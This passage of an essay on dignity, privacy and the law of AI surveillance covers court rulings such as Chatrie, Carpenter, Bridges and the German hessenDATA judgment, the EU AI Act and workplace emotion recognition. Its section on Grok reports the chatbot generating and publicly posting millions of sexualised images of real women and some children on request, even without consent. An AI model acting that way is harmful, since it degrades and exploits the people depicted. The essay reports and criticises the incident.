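In 2005 Germany passed a law that let the defence minister, as a last resort, order the air force to shoot down a hijacked plane if someone was about to use it as a weapon. The law responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to an incident in 2003, when an armed man in a light aircraft threatened to crash into the European Central Bank's tower in Frankfurt. Six people challenged the law in court, arguing that it could affect them because they often flew.

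Suppose a hijacked plane with 100 passengers is heading for a stadium that holds 50,000 people. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* rejects deciding such a case by counting lives, which would favor shooting the plane down. The court reasoned that the passengers are helpless, and that a state that kills them to save others treats them as objects in its rescue operation.

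Defenders of the law argued that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. The judges replied that a life has the same protection however little of it remains. They added that nobody on the ground could be sure of the facts, since a pilots' association had told the court that interceptor crews get vague information at best. They called it a fiction that people consent to this risk when they board. The most serious argument was that the state must also protect the people in the stadium. The judges accepted that duty, but held that the state may fulfil it only by means the constitution allows.

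The court saw no violation of dignity if only the hijackers were on board. Holding attackers responsible for their own choices treats them as subjects, so the court could apply an ordinary proportionality test. Under that test, a measure must have a legitimate aim, serve it, be necessary, and not do more harm than good. The court could not apply this test to the passengers' dignity. The court's president, Hans-Jürgen Papier, said that the protection of dignity "is strict and an infringement is not permissible", according to DW's *Court Scraps Law on Shooting Down Hijacked Planes* (2006).

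Many people find this hard to accept. In 2016 German television broadcast a film of Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror*, in which a fighter pilot shoots down an airliner to save a full stadium. About 87% of the viewers who voted acquitted him. Their verdict is compatible with the judgment, because the court decided only that parliament could not authorise the killing in advance. It left open whether such a pilot would be guilty of a crime.

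If dignity can never be outweighed, surveillance that violates it can't be justified, whatever crimes it would have prevented. Judges therefore have good reason to usually avoid finding a violation, as they did with the census.

### Whether judgment by a machine violates dignity

The complaint about machine judgment can be set out as an argument:

1. Anyone who makes a serious decision about a person owes her consideration as an individual.
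2. A statistical system treats her as an instance of a class, because it scores her by what happened with other people who had similar records.
3. So a decision by such a system does not give her what she is owed.

An example from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (1977) supports the claim that people are owed individual consideration. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The chance that any given spectator sneaked in is 50.1%, which in theory is enough to win a civil lawsuit, yet it seems unjust to make a spectator pay on that evidence. Some serious decisions don't require individual consideration, though. A city that allocates places at a popular school by lottery doesn't insult the applicants by not considering them individually. The claim is most convincing when a decision depends on what someone did or deserves.

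Ordinary people seem to make a similar distinction. In a 2018 experiment by Min Kyung Lee, participants thought an algorithm was as fair as a human manager at scheduling work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating performance.

One reply to the claim about classes is that human officials use categories too. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that nearly every decision relies on generalisations. A judge who grants bail because a man has a job and a family is predicting his behaviour from how similar people behave. A model with 500 variables can draw finer distinctions than a judge who considers five. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen has proposed that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information about her. By that standard, a model may treat people as individuals better than a judge does.

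Another philosopher, Benjamin Eidelson, gives a more demanding account. Treating someone as an individual means giving weight to the choices by which they have shaped their life, and recognising that they can still choose differently. Refusing someone a loan because of their neighbours' debts fails this test, while basing the decision on their own repayments comes closer to passing it. But a bank clerk can fail it as easily as a computer can. Dutch officials failed it when they themselves decided to demand whole allowances back over small mistakes.

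A human decision-maker can at least hear a reason that nobody anticipated. A scoring system with fixed inputs cannot take into account that a woman missed a payment because she was in hospital. Language models weaken this contrast because they can read a letter in which she explains this and change their recommendation, although people dispute whether they understand it in the sense that matters for dignity.

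Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that in a democracy the people who judge should themselves be liable to judgment, and a machine cannot be put on trial. This argument fits Waldron's idea of equal rank and would apply even to a perfect system. It works well for juries but is less convincing for asylum claims, because the official deciding the claim will almost certainly never have to seek asylum.

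A decision that uses a risk score may still give someone individual consideration, even if the score alone does not. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis based partly on a risk score. He argued that using a score built on group data violated his right to an individualized sentence. In 2016 the state's supreme court ruled against him because the score had been only one factor among several. This reasoning depends on judges actually considering the other factors, and the experiments on human review give some reason to doubt that they do.

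The argument is therefore a sound objection to any process that judges a person's conduct but cannot consider her answer, but not to machines in general.

### Sexual images of real people

In late December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI made it easier to edit pictures on the social network X with its chatbot, Grok. Users could also reply to a woman's photograph and tell Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly in the same thread. Use rose sharply on 31 December, after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

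Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexual (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*; The Decoder, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*).

| | *New York Times* | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images posted by Grok | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
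| Images analysed | 525,000 | random sample of 20,000 |
| What counted | sexualised images of women | sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Estimate | at least 1.8 million (41%) | about 3 million (65%) |

The Center's definition included people in underwear or swimwear, and some of the people shown may have consented or may not exist, so the 3 million figure is not a count of victims. The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Given sampling error alone, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

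Humiliation describes the wrong in these images better than loss of privacy does. A fake picture reveals nothing about the woman's body, but strangers undressed and posed her likeness, often in front of the people she had been talking to. In Waldron's terms, they publicly denied that she ranked as their equal. An "AI-generated" label would have corrected no false belief and repaired little of the damage, because everyone who read the thread could already see that somebody had asked a chatbot to make the picture.

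On 8 January X allowed only paying users to generate images through Grok's account. A spokesman for the British prime minister objected that this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. The objection resembles Kant's view that dignity has no price. The following week X said it would no longer let anyone use the account to depict real people in revealing clothing. According to Conger and colleagues, Grok's separate app and website still allowed users to make sexual content in private.

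In June 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner found that X and xAI had broken the country's privacy law over explicit deepfakes generated by Grok. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) treats any image that appears to show an identifiable person as that person's personal information, even if what it shows is false. The companies therefore needed the person's express consent. They argued that users bear primary responsibility for what they create, but the commissioner responded that the companies had built, hosted and offered the tool as a business. X had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users, while xAI said it had no reliable way to count such images in its own app. The commissioner recommended suspending the image function until better safeguards were in place but could not compel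 the companies to comply, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026).

European officials came closer to the language of dignity. When the European Commission opened an investigation into X in January, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen called sexual deepfakes "a violent, unacceptable form of degradation", as Politis' *'X' Rated* reported. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), however, the legal question is whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features.

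Britain made creating such images a crime in February 2026, and since May US platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. According to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026), an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect at the start of December. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce those it has. Slow enforcement in Britain supports her doubt about adding rules. The regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January and had not reached a decision by mid-October, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The same article cites a Reuters report that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

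### Emotion recognition and constant monitoring at work

Some call centres monitor their staff with *emotion recognition* software, which infers feelings from a voice, a face or other bodily signals. In 2019 the *New York Times* described a system at the insurer MetLife that showed agents a coffee cup icon if they sounded tired and a heart icon if they did not sound warm enough.

Emotion recognition often rests on weak science. In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research on facial expressions and found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when angry, and also scowl for other reasons. A worker who loses a bonus because a camera mistook concentration for anger has an ordinary complaint about accuracy.

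The dignity objection would remain even if the software worked better. An employer pays for a worker's time and effort, and normally has to ask if he wants to know how she feels. She can then answer, joke or tell him it is none of his business. Software that infers her feelings from her voice removes that choice, which comes close to treating her as an object to measure. Margalit's test leads to a similar conclusion, because the worker has a sound reason to feel demeaned when a machine corrects the warmth of her voice all day. The EU now bans emotion recognition at work, except for medical or safety reasons.

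Employers can reply that workers accept monitoring in exchange for a wage, but this argument is weak where every local employer uses the same system. A stronger argument is that good managers have always watched for unhappy staff. However, a manager who notices that someone is upset can ask why, and the worker can also see how the manager is feeling.

Constant monitoring of movements raises a problem of unequal standing. In 2023 the French data protection authority objected to scanners in Amazon's warehouses that flagged pauses of ten minutes or more and any item a worker stowed less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Amazon rejected the findings and appealed. The scanners recorded nothing intimate, so the limited-access and contextual-integrity theories of privacy provide little basis for a complaint. But a worker who may have to account for every pause has less standing than the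 managers, who set the limits and do not carry scanners themselves.

Safety monitoring is easier to defend. The sociologist Karen Levy found that American truck drivers resented cameras that tracked their eyes for signs of fatigue, and many considered them an insult to their skill. But a driver who falls asleep can kill other people, and a camera that only sounds an alarm in the cab interferes less with the driver's dignity than one that sends the pictures to an employer.

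### A profile that nobody uses

Suppose a government computer compiles a profile of a woman from her purchases, journeys and posts. No official opens it, and the system deletes it after a year. The American judge Richard Posner argued in 2005 that machine processing cannot by itself invade privacy, because a computer is not a sentient being. On his view, the profile has not invaded her privacy.

Under the German rule against cataloguing personalities, the answer is the opposite, because a profile can violate the rule without a human reading it. The philosopher Stanley Benn gave a related reason in 1971, arguing that secret observation wrongs people by deceiving them about the world in which they make their choices. The woman chooses what to buy and write believing that she is unobserved. Benn's reason would no longer apply if the government announced that it profiled everyone, but the objection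 to treating people as information objects would remain.

The other accounts are less decisive. Margalit's definition doesn't require the woman to feel humiliated, but it is unclear whether an unread file injures her self-respect. Nobody has lowered her rank either, which is clearest if the computer profiles ministers too. Most people's intuitions are also weaker here than about the Grok images. This uncertainty is a reason to treat the profile as a possible violation of dignity, and to base the argument for banning such profiles mainly on what officials might do with them.

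### Two critics and the replies to them

In a 2003 editorial titled "Dignity is a useless concept", the bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued that dignity means no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy. The census judgment could support her view, because it derives from dignity a right to make one's own decisions about data. Benn's objection to secret observation is also about choice. Autonomy would account for much of the reasoning in both cases.

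Autonomy does less to explain what is wrong with the Grok images. Politicians do not consent to newspaper cartoons of themselves, yet most people think cartoonists may publish them. A sexual deepfake also lacks consent, but it differs from such a cartoon because it degrades the person shown. A sexual image of a baby wrongs the baby, who has no autonomy yet, and the parents' permission would make the wrong worse. Macklin could say that "respect for persons" covers these cases. But if that phrase forbids degrading people who cannot choose, it means roughly what others mean by dignity, and the disagreement is about which word to use.

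The psychologist Steven Pinker raised different objections in "The Stupidity of Dignity" (2008), arguing that ideas of dignity vary between times and places, that people readily trade dignity for other goods, as when they undergo a colonoscopy, and that governments and religions have used it to justify repression. A French case supports his last point. Manuel Wackenheim, a man with dwarfism, earned his living by letting people throw him in nightclubs. In 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld a ban on the spectacle on grounds of human dignity, although Wackenheim wanted to continue and argued that dignity consisted in having a job. A government could interpret dignity just as broadly to ban AI-generated satire of its leaders.

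Defenders answer that the colonoscopy example confuses looking dignified with having worth and rank. The patient looks undignified for half an hour, but the doctor has asked for consent, explains what is happening and stops if told to, so the patient's worth and rank are unaffected. This reply works for the colonoscopy but not for Wackenheim's case, where the judges invoked dignity against a man's own choice. Dignity is safest as a limit on what people may do to others without their consent, and most open to abuse when officials use it to overrule adults' choices about their own lives.

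### What dignity explains

Suppose a man uses a downloaded model to make a sexual image of a colleague, looks at it once and deletes it. Nobody learns anything about her, and she is no worse off. If he has wronged her, neither privacy nor harm easily explains why, but dignity does, because he made her likeness into a thing for his use. Someone could object that a private fantasy does the same and wrongs nobody. The reply has to be that making a realistic picture of her is an act and not just a thought, and people will disagree about how much that matters. British law at least partly supports the view that she is wronged, since it covers making such an image as well as sharing it.

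Dignity also explains why some people reject certain practices whatever their benefits. A complete profile of every resident, for example, would probably help the police solve some murders. Someone who objects to the profiles only because of the harm they do has to weigh that harm against the number of murders solved, and most courts would weigh a loss of privacy in the same way. Under the limit that the German judges set in 1983, the state may not compile the profiles, however many murders they would solve.

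## What the law treats as a search or an interference with rights

A police force can lawfully hold a lot of information about a woman it does not suspect of any crime, including photographs of her number plate from its cameras, phone location records bought from a data broker, and her public posts. If an officer uses a language model to combine these records, it may infer where she worships and that she is having treatment for cancer, although no single record shows either. Most surveillance rules control how officials obtain information and do little to regulate how they use it later. American judges have only begun to decide whether combining lawfully held records can itself breach a right. European courts generally treat combining them as an interference with her rights, which the state must justify.

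### The American test

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. The police normally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A judge may grant one only if there is *probable cause*, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence, and the warrant specifies what the police may search. But if what officials did was not a "search", the amendment does not apply, so they need neither a warrant nor a reason.

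Judges used to look mainly for a physical intrusion on someone's property. That changed with *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which FBI agents had recorded a gambler's calls with a device attached to the outside of a public phone booth. Under the resulting test, officials carry out a search when they intrude on something a person seeks to keep private and society accepts that expectation of privacy as reasonable.

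The Supreme Court then limited the test. Under the third-party doctrine, a person has no constitutional privacy interest in information voluntarily given to someone else. The court applied this to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979, reasoning that customers accept the risk that a company will pass their information on. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), which involved police following a car with a beeper, the court added that drivers cannot expect privacy in their movements on public roads. These rules would leave the woman with almost no protection, because she shared her location with an app, drove on public roads and published her posts.

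Under the *mosaic theory*, many small observations can add up to a search even if none of them is a search alone. The federal appeals court in Washington adopted this theory in 2010, in the case that became *United States v. Jones*. It reasoned that one visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but the same visit followed a few weeks later by a trip to a baby shop reveals much more. When *Jones* reached the Supreme Court, five justices agreed that long-term GPS tracking invades a reasonable expectation of privacy, but the Court based its decision on the trespass of attaching the device.

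The legal scholar Orin Kerr objected in 2012 that police can't tell from the mosaic theory when lawful watching becomes a search. They would need to know how many days of watching are too many, and whether a week of camera footage and a week of phone records count separately or together. AI makes this harder, since one request to a model can draw on dozens of sources. Defenders of the theory reply that judges already draw similarly uncertain lines, such as how long officers may detain a driver at the roadside.

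In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court came close to adopting the theory. Police investigating robberies had obtained, without a warrant, records of the phone towers to which Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected. By five votes to four, the Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. The records let police trace his past movements, even into private places, and such records existed for almost everyone. The Court declined to apply the third-party doctrine because people can hardly live without a phone and so do not really choose to share its location. The majority called the decision narrow and left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also be a search.

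### Chatrie v. United States

In May 2019 a man with a gun robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Footage showed him apparently talking on a phone as he approached, but the police had no suspect. They obtained a *geofence warrant* for Google's records. Such a warrant orders a company to disclose whose phones were in a given area at a given time. Google's Location History service, which more than 500 million people had switched on, recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

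The search had three steps:

1. Google supplied an hour of location data, without names, for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union. There were 19 users.
2. The police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including movements outside the circle.
3. The police chose three of the nine, and Google named them.

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, who pleaded guilty but appealed over the use of the location data. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States*, by six votes to three, that obtaining the data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of the six.

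Kagan found Location History more revealing than the records in *Carpenter*. Phone towers had located Carpenter about 101 times a day, each time to within an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles. Location History takes about 720 readings a day and can show which floor of a building someone is on. Two hours of it therefore contain about 60 readings, more than half the number the towers recorded for Carpenter in a day. Many people also use Location History as a diary, so they reasonably regard it as their own, like emails or photographs stored on Google's servers.

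The government argued that two hours of movements reveal too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that two hours are enough to reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally. She also rejected the idea that a search begins only after officials have learned a certain amount. In *Katz*, the agents had recorded just 18 minutes of calls. The police could also choose their two hours afterwards from a database that covered everyone all the time, so the short period helped them more than it limited them. Officers could easily evade a time limit, too, by making two short requests with a gap between them.

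The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location, because Location History is optional and only about a third of Google's account holders used it. Kagan answered that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on, and warned some that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, but did not say how often or how precisely it would track them. She added that nearly everything people do on a phone requires opting in to something, so if opting in removed constitutional protection, emails and calendars would lose it too.

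The decision makes the mosaic theory largely unnecessary for phone location data, because obtaining even a small amount counts as a search. The theory still matters for records that are not protected individually, such as sightings of a car on public roads.

### Gorsuch's property theory and Alito's dissent

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but rejected the *Katz* test, which in his view leaves judges to guess what privacy people expect. He asked why tracking Chatrie digitally for two hours should be a search when an officer could follow him for two hours without conducting one. He argued instead that the Fourth Amendment protects a person's "effects", meaning personal property, and that the data belonged to Chatrie. Google called it his information in its terms and let him edit, export or delete it. Gorsuch reasoned that people still own data they store with Google,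 just as they still own a dog they leave with a neighbour.

Gorsuch's theory is clearer than the *Katz* test when someone controls a record, but it would give less protection to the woman in the police files, because she can't edit or delete the sightings of her number plate and the police took those pictures themselves. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove (TeachPrivacy, 2026) doubts more generally that people have the property rights in their data that Gorsuch assumes.

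Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, thought the third-party doctrine plainly applied. He compared Google to a travel agency that keeps notes on a customer's trips, with the customer's permission, and uses them for its own business. He argued that a nineteenth-century court could have ordered the agency to produce the notes, and nobody would have called that a search of the customer. He also argued that the case differed from *Carpenter* because the request covered only two hours, centred on a public place and concerned a service that most people did not use. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but agreed with Alito that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements.

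Alito's best point is that the limits of the new rule are unclear. Bank records can also show which clinics and churches a person pays, yet under the 1976 decision the police can still obtain them without a warrant. He asked whether *Chatrie* now protects Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments, and the majority did not say. His comparison with the travel agency is weaker, because no travel agency kept minute-by-minute records on hundreds of millions of people.

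### What Chatrie left open

The justices sent the question of whether the warrant itself was valid back to the appeals court. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have held that the last two steps were unlawful, because the police chose whom to investigate further without returning to a judge. The police had at first asked for more data on all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. The movements of three of the nine people they chose included visits to homes, a school and a hospital.

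Judges could set very different standards for geofence warrants. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) describes a strict standard that would require probable cause to believe that everyone in the area had committed the crime, which would rule out most of these warrants. Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested at the hearing that it might be enough if everyone there was a likely suspect or witness. That would help detectives, but if someone broke a window at a protest, it could expose every marcher's location data. In 2024, one federal appeals court held that the Constitution prohibits geofence warrants altogether, according to the digital rights group EFF.

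Chatrie will probably gain nothing from the ruling. Under the *good-faith exception*, prosecutors may use evidence from a defective warrant if the officers reasonably relied on it, and NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says the exception will probably apply to him. Google has stored Location History on users' phones since July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. But other companies still collect location data. NC Criminal Law gives the example of Starbucks, whose app may record a customer's precise location.

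*Chatrie* also affects other *reverse searches*, in which the police start with a place or an activity and ask a company who was involved. They might ask who searched for a poison before a murder, or who typed a particular request into a chatbot. State courts disagreed about such searches before *Chatrie*. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, Colorado's highest court required a warrant for a search by keyword in 2023, while Pennsylvania's decided in 2025 that none was necessary. Conversations with a chatbot resemble the emails and photographs that Kagan said people regard as their own, so there is a good argument for protecting them, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on them.

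Calling something a search also does not guarantee much protection. Solove cites a study in which judges eventually approved 98% of warrant applications and spent a median of three minutes on each. To get a warrant, officers must still give a reason in advance, and the officer who asked a model about the woman would have had none. The warrant also leaves a record that a defendant can challenge.

### Licence plate records

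The closest American case to hers is *United States v. Kyle*. In May 2026 an Oklahoma deputy sheriff, Freddie Alaniz, saw Melisa Kyle change lanes without signalling. Because her car had California plates, he looked it up in the national database of Flock, a number plate camera company, and found about 50 sightings in several states over a month. He stopped her, questioned her about her travels, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine, according to Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence*.

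On 1 October Judge Sara Hill excluded the evidence. She held that the deputy had prolonged the stop unlawfully and, separately, that looking up a month of Kyle's movements without a warrant was an unconstitutional search. Hill objected to a system that records every passing car and lets an officer reconstruct one driver's travels at any time and for any purpose, even though anyone could have seen Kyle's car at each recorded location. She conceded that plate cameras reveal less than phones do.

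Most judges have decided the other way (MacLean and Zwillinger, 2026, *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment*). A federal judge in Virginia upheld Norfolk's plate cameras because they did not cover the whole city and could not reconstruct all of a driver's movements. This approach also has a drawback, because it would no longer protect a city that added enough cameras, and nobody knows how many that is. Kagan's opinion gives some support to each side. It rejects the idea that a small amount of data is harmless, but it distinguishes *Knotts* partly because a beeper on public roads cannot follow anyone indoors.

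Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, reads the recent cases as a sign that plate cameras are unconstitutional. That is a prediction, and the law is not yet settled, because *Kyle* does not bind other judges and three federal appeals courts are still considering the issue. Cities may restrict the cameras before the courts do. Tokson counts more than 80 that have cancelled or declined to renew contracts for them.

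### Data the government buys or already holds

*Chatrie* concerned data that the police had forced a company to hand over. When an agency instead buys location records from a broker, as Amodei complained that the US government may do, it forces no one. Defenders of such purchases can argue that an official who buys what any advertiser could buy has not intruded on anyone. Laperruque and Ringrose answer that a phone owner whose prayer app sells her location has agreed to the sale even less than Chatrie agreed to Google's tracking, and that a payment should not change her rights.

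The reply defeats the argument that she gave up her privacy by using the app. It is a weaker answer to the argument that the government doesn't need a search when a seller is willing to provide the data, which the Supreme Court has not addressed. In *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, Solove (2026) answers only "Maybe" to whether the government may still buy personal data. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* warns that the Fourth Amendment may not cover purchases at all unless the law changes dramatically.

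US Immigration and Customs Enforcement also argues that buying location data raises no constitutional problem if the data is linked to a phone's advertising number instead of its phone number. This argument is weak in practice because a phone that spends every night at one address usually identifies its owner. Google's first two sets of data about Chatrie also had no names, but the Supreme Court did not say at which step the search took place. Challenges are rare because agencies seldom reveal their purchases. Congress could act faster than the courts. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to require a court order for such purchases, but it did not become law.

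The traditional American view is that once police have lawfully obtained information, they may study it as they like. But lawfully holding something does not always give them permission to search it. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that officers who lawfully take a phone during an arrest still need a warrant to search it, partly because different kinds of data "reveal much more in combination than any isolated record".

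A federal appeals court in New York applied similar reasoning to a database in 2019. The government had lawfully intercepted emails of foreigners abroad, including some exchanged with Agron Hasbajrami, a US resident. The court held that searching the stored emails for a particular person was a separate event that had to be reasonable in its own right. A trial judge later found that such searches about Hasbajrami had violated the Fourth Amendment, but did not exclude the evidence. If other courts extend this ruling to plate sightings and purchased records, the officer's request to the model could be a search even though collecting the data was not.

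It is also unclear when an AI system's work becomes a search. Software might profile everyone in a database and show officials only a few names. Law & Liberty's *Chatrie and the Long and Winding Road to Privacy* notes that Gorsuch would say a search happened as soon as Google went through its customers' data for the police, before any officer saw the results. On that view, if the records were her property, profiling the woman could be a search even if no human read her profile. The majority has not taken a position, so an American agency that uses AI to analyse bought or stored records cannot be sure whether it needs a warrant.

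### Private life under the European Convention

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. Since *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights has treated a systematic file on someone as an interference even if the information in it is public, as it did in Glukhin's case. The woman's profile would therefore be an interference, although every item in it was lawful to obtain. The argument would mostly be about whether the state could justify the profile as proportionate and based on a sufficiently clear law.

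The court rejected Russia's justification in Glukhin's case. It doubted that Russian law was clear enough, because the law allowed the authorities to process biometric data in connection with almost any court proceedings, with hardly any safeguards. The court required the strongest justification for live face recognition, and found that even under an adequate law, using face recognition against a peaceful protester for a minor offence was not necessary. It awarded Glukhin €9,800. The court did not rule out all police use of the technology, so a state with clearer rules and a serious crime to solve could win a similar case.

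Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought the leading British case on live face recognition after South Wales Police scanned crowds in Cardiff while he was Christmas shopping in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. The system deleted the data of people who matched nobody on the watchlist. In *Bridges v. South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found the force's use of the technology unlawful because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to put the cameras. The force had also prepared a deficient impact assessment and had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

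Bridges lost on proportionality. His lawyers argued that the court should weigh the effect on everyone scanned, not only on him, and the force's cameras may have scanned 500,000 faces. The judges replied that the effect on Bridges was negligible, and that a negligible effect does not gain weight because many other people experience it too. This reasoning prevents courts from treating a trivial complaint as serious just because many people share it. But it also leaves out harms of AI surveillance that exist only at scale, such as the loss of anonymity in a whole city, which no single passer-by can show in her own case.

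### The German ruling on police data analysis

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court came closest to answering the question about combined records. Police in Hesse used hessenDATA, a platform built on Palantir software, to search separate police databases together and find connections between people, places and events. The court ruled on Hesse's law and a similar one in Hamburg on 16 February 2023.

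The judges held that automated analysis of stored data interferes with the right to informational self-determination, even if the police collected all of the data lawfully. The analysis can add to the intrusion of the original collection because it can produce new knowledge about a person. For example, someone who once reported a burglary might turn up in an investigation of a neighbour without having done anything to attract attention. The judges expected self-learning systems to be especially intrusive because people may be unable to trace how the systems reach their results.

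The seriousness of the interference depends on how much data the police analyse, what kind it is and what the software can do with it. Lawmakers can therefore either allow far-reaching analysis only when there is a sufficiently specific danger to something as important as life or liberty, or permit analysis more often but limit the data and methods, for example by excluding witnesses' records or recordings from bugged homes. Hesse and Hamburg had done neither adequately. The court struck down Hamburg's provision and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own, restricting its use in the meantime.

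Unlike the British judges in *Bridges*, the German court considers a measure more serious when it affects more unsuspected people. Its approach also avoids the main difficulty of the mosaic theory, which is deciding when lawful observations become a search. The court treats the analysis as an interference from the start and requires a stronger justification the more intrusive it is. The drawback is that police must predict how judges will assess each new piece of software, which is no easier than working out how many days of observation amount to a search.

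### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which lawmakers adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI in advance instead of leaving each to a later lawsuit. These bans matter most for surveillance:

| Banned practice | Main exceptions or limits |
|---|---|
| Live face identification by police in public places | Certain victims and missing people, grave threats, suspects in listed serious crimes |
| Building face databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or camera footage | None |
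| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Software may support a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime |
| Using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully obtained biometric data |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Scoring people's social behaviour, if it leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment | Evaluations for a specific lawful purpose |

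The ban on live identification covers faces and other biometric features, such as the way a person walks. Police may still use it to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it against a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, and to look for suspects in crimes on a list that includes murder, rape and armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

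Even then, a member state must first pass its own law permitting the practice. A judge or independent authority must authorise each use, although in an emergency police may start first and apply within 24 hours. If the request is refused, the police must stop and delete the results. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for, and must complete an impact assessment. London's practice of scanning for more than 17,000 people at once would be hard to fit within these limits, but the act does not apply in Britain.

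The act treats identification from stored pictures more leniently than live identification. If Moscow were in the EU, the act would have barred police from using the underground cameras to search for Glukhin live, since his offence was far too minor, but the ban would not have covered matching his face to the Telegram photographs. Hungary's plan to fine people at Pride marches would likewise be illegal if police used live cameras, but the ban would not apply if they checked recordings afterwards. The act instead classes stored-picture searches as "high-risk". Police may not run them indiscriminately, without a link to a crime or a missing person, and generally need authorisation no later than 48 hours after the search.

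In 2026 the EU postponed those rules for high-risk systems when it amended the act through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify its technology laws. The Omnibus also added the ban on "nudification" tools and left the ban on live identification and its exceptions in place.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans listed above | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Fines for breaking them, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
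| Ban on AI tools for sexual images without consent or of children | none | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as stored-picture identification, policing, migration and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Supporters of the delay said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. People whose faces police look up in stored pictures will go another 16 months without the act's safeguards, though Article 8 and data protection law still apply. The act also does not ban combining lawful police records. A platform like hessenDATA may count as high-risk if it profiles people during investigations, but the constitutional limits on it come from the German court.

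The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. The Convention has no such exemption. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated Article 8 because it lacked adequate safeguards. The court accepted that states may intercept in bulk, but said the interference grows more serious as agencies move from gathering messages to searching them and having analysts read them. In the United States, the majority in *Carpenter* said its opinion did not address foreign affairs or national security.

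### China's rules

China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 addresses the question about combined records, at least for companies, which may process already public information within reasonable limits but need a person's consent if doing so would greatly affect her rights. Rules that took effect in June 2025 require companies using face recognition to offer another way to verify identity if one would achieve the same purpose, and ban face recognition devices in private spaces such as hotel rooms and public toilets.

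The state has much more freedom. Cameras that identify people in public places must be necessary for public security and have clear signs, but police would cite public security anyway. Officials must stay within their legal powers, but they need not inform people if doing so would impede their work. Chinese courts can review some individual decisions by officials but cannot strike down a law for violating the constitution. The police platform in Xinjiang combined records much as hessenDATA did, but the people it flagged had no independent court that could rule against the system itself.

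## Defining, counting and predicting harm

Even where an independent court can rule against a surveillance system, someone has to show how the system affected people. Suppose a city of 500,000 wants software to analyse video from its 300 street cameras. The software would count crowds, alert staff to fights, and let police search the past 30 days of recordings for a particular face.

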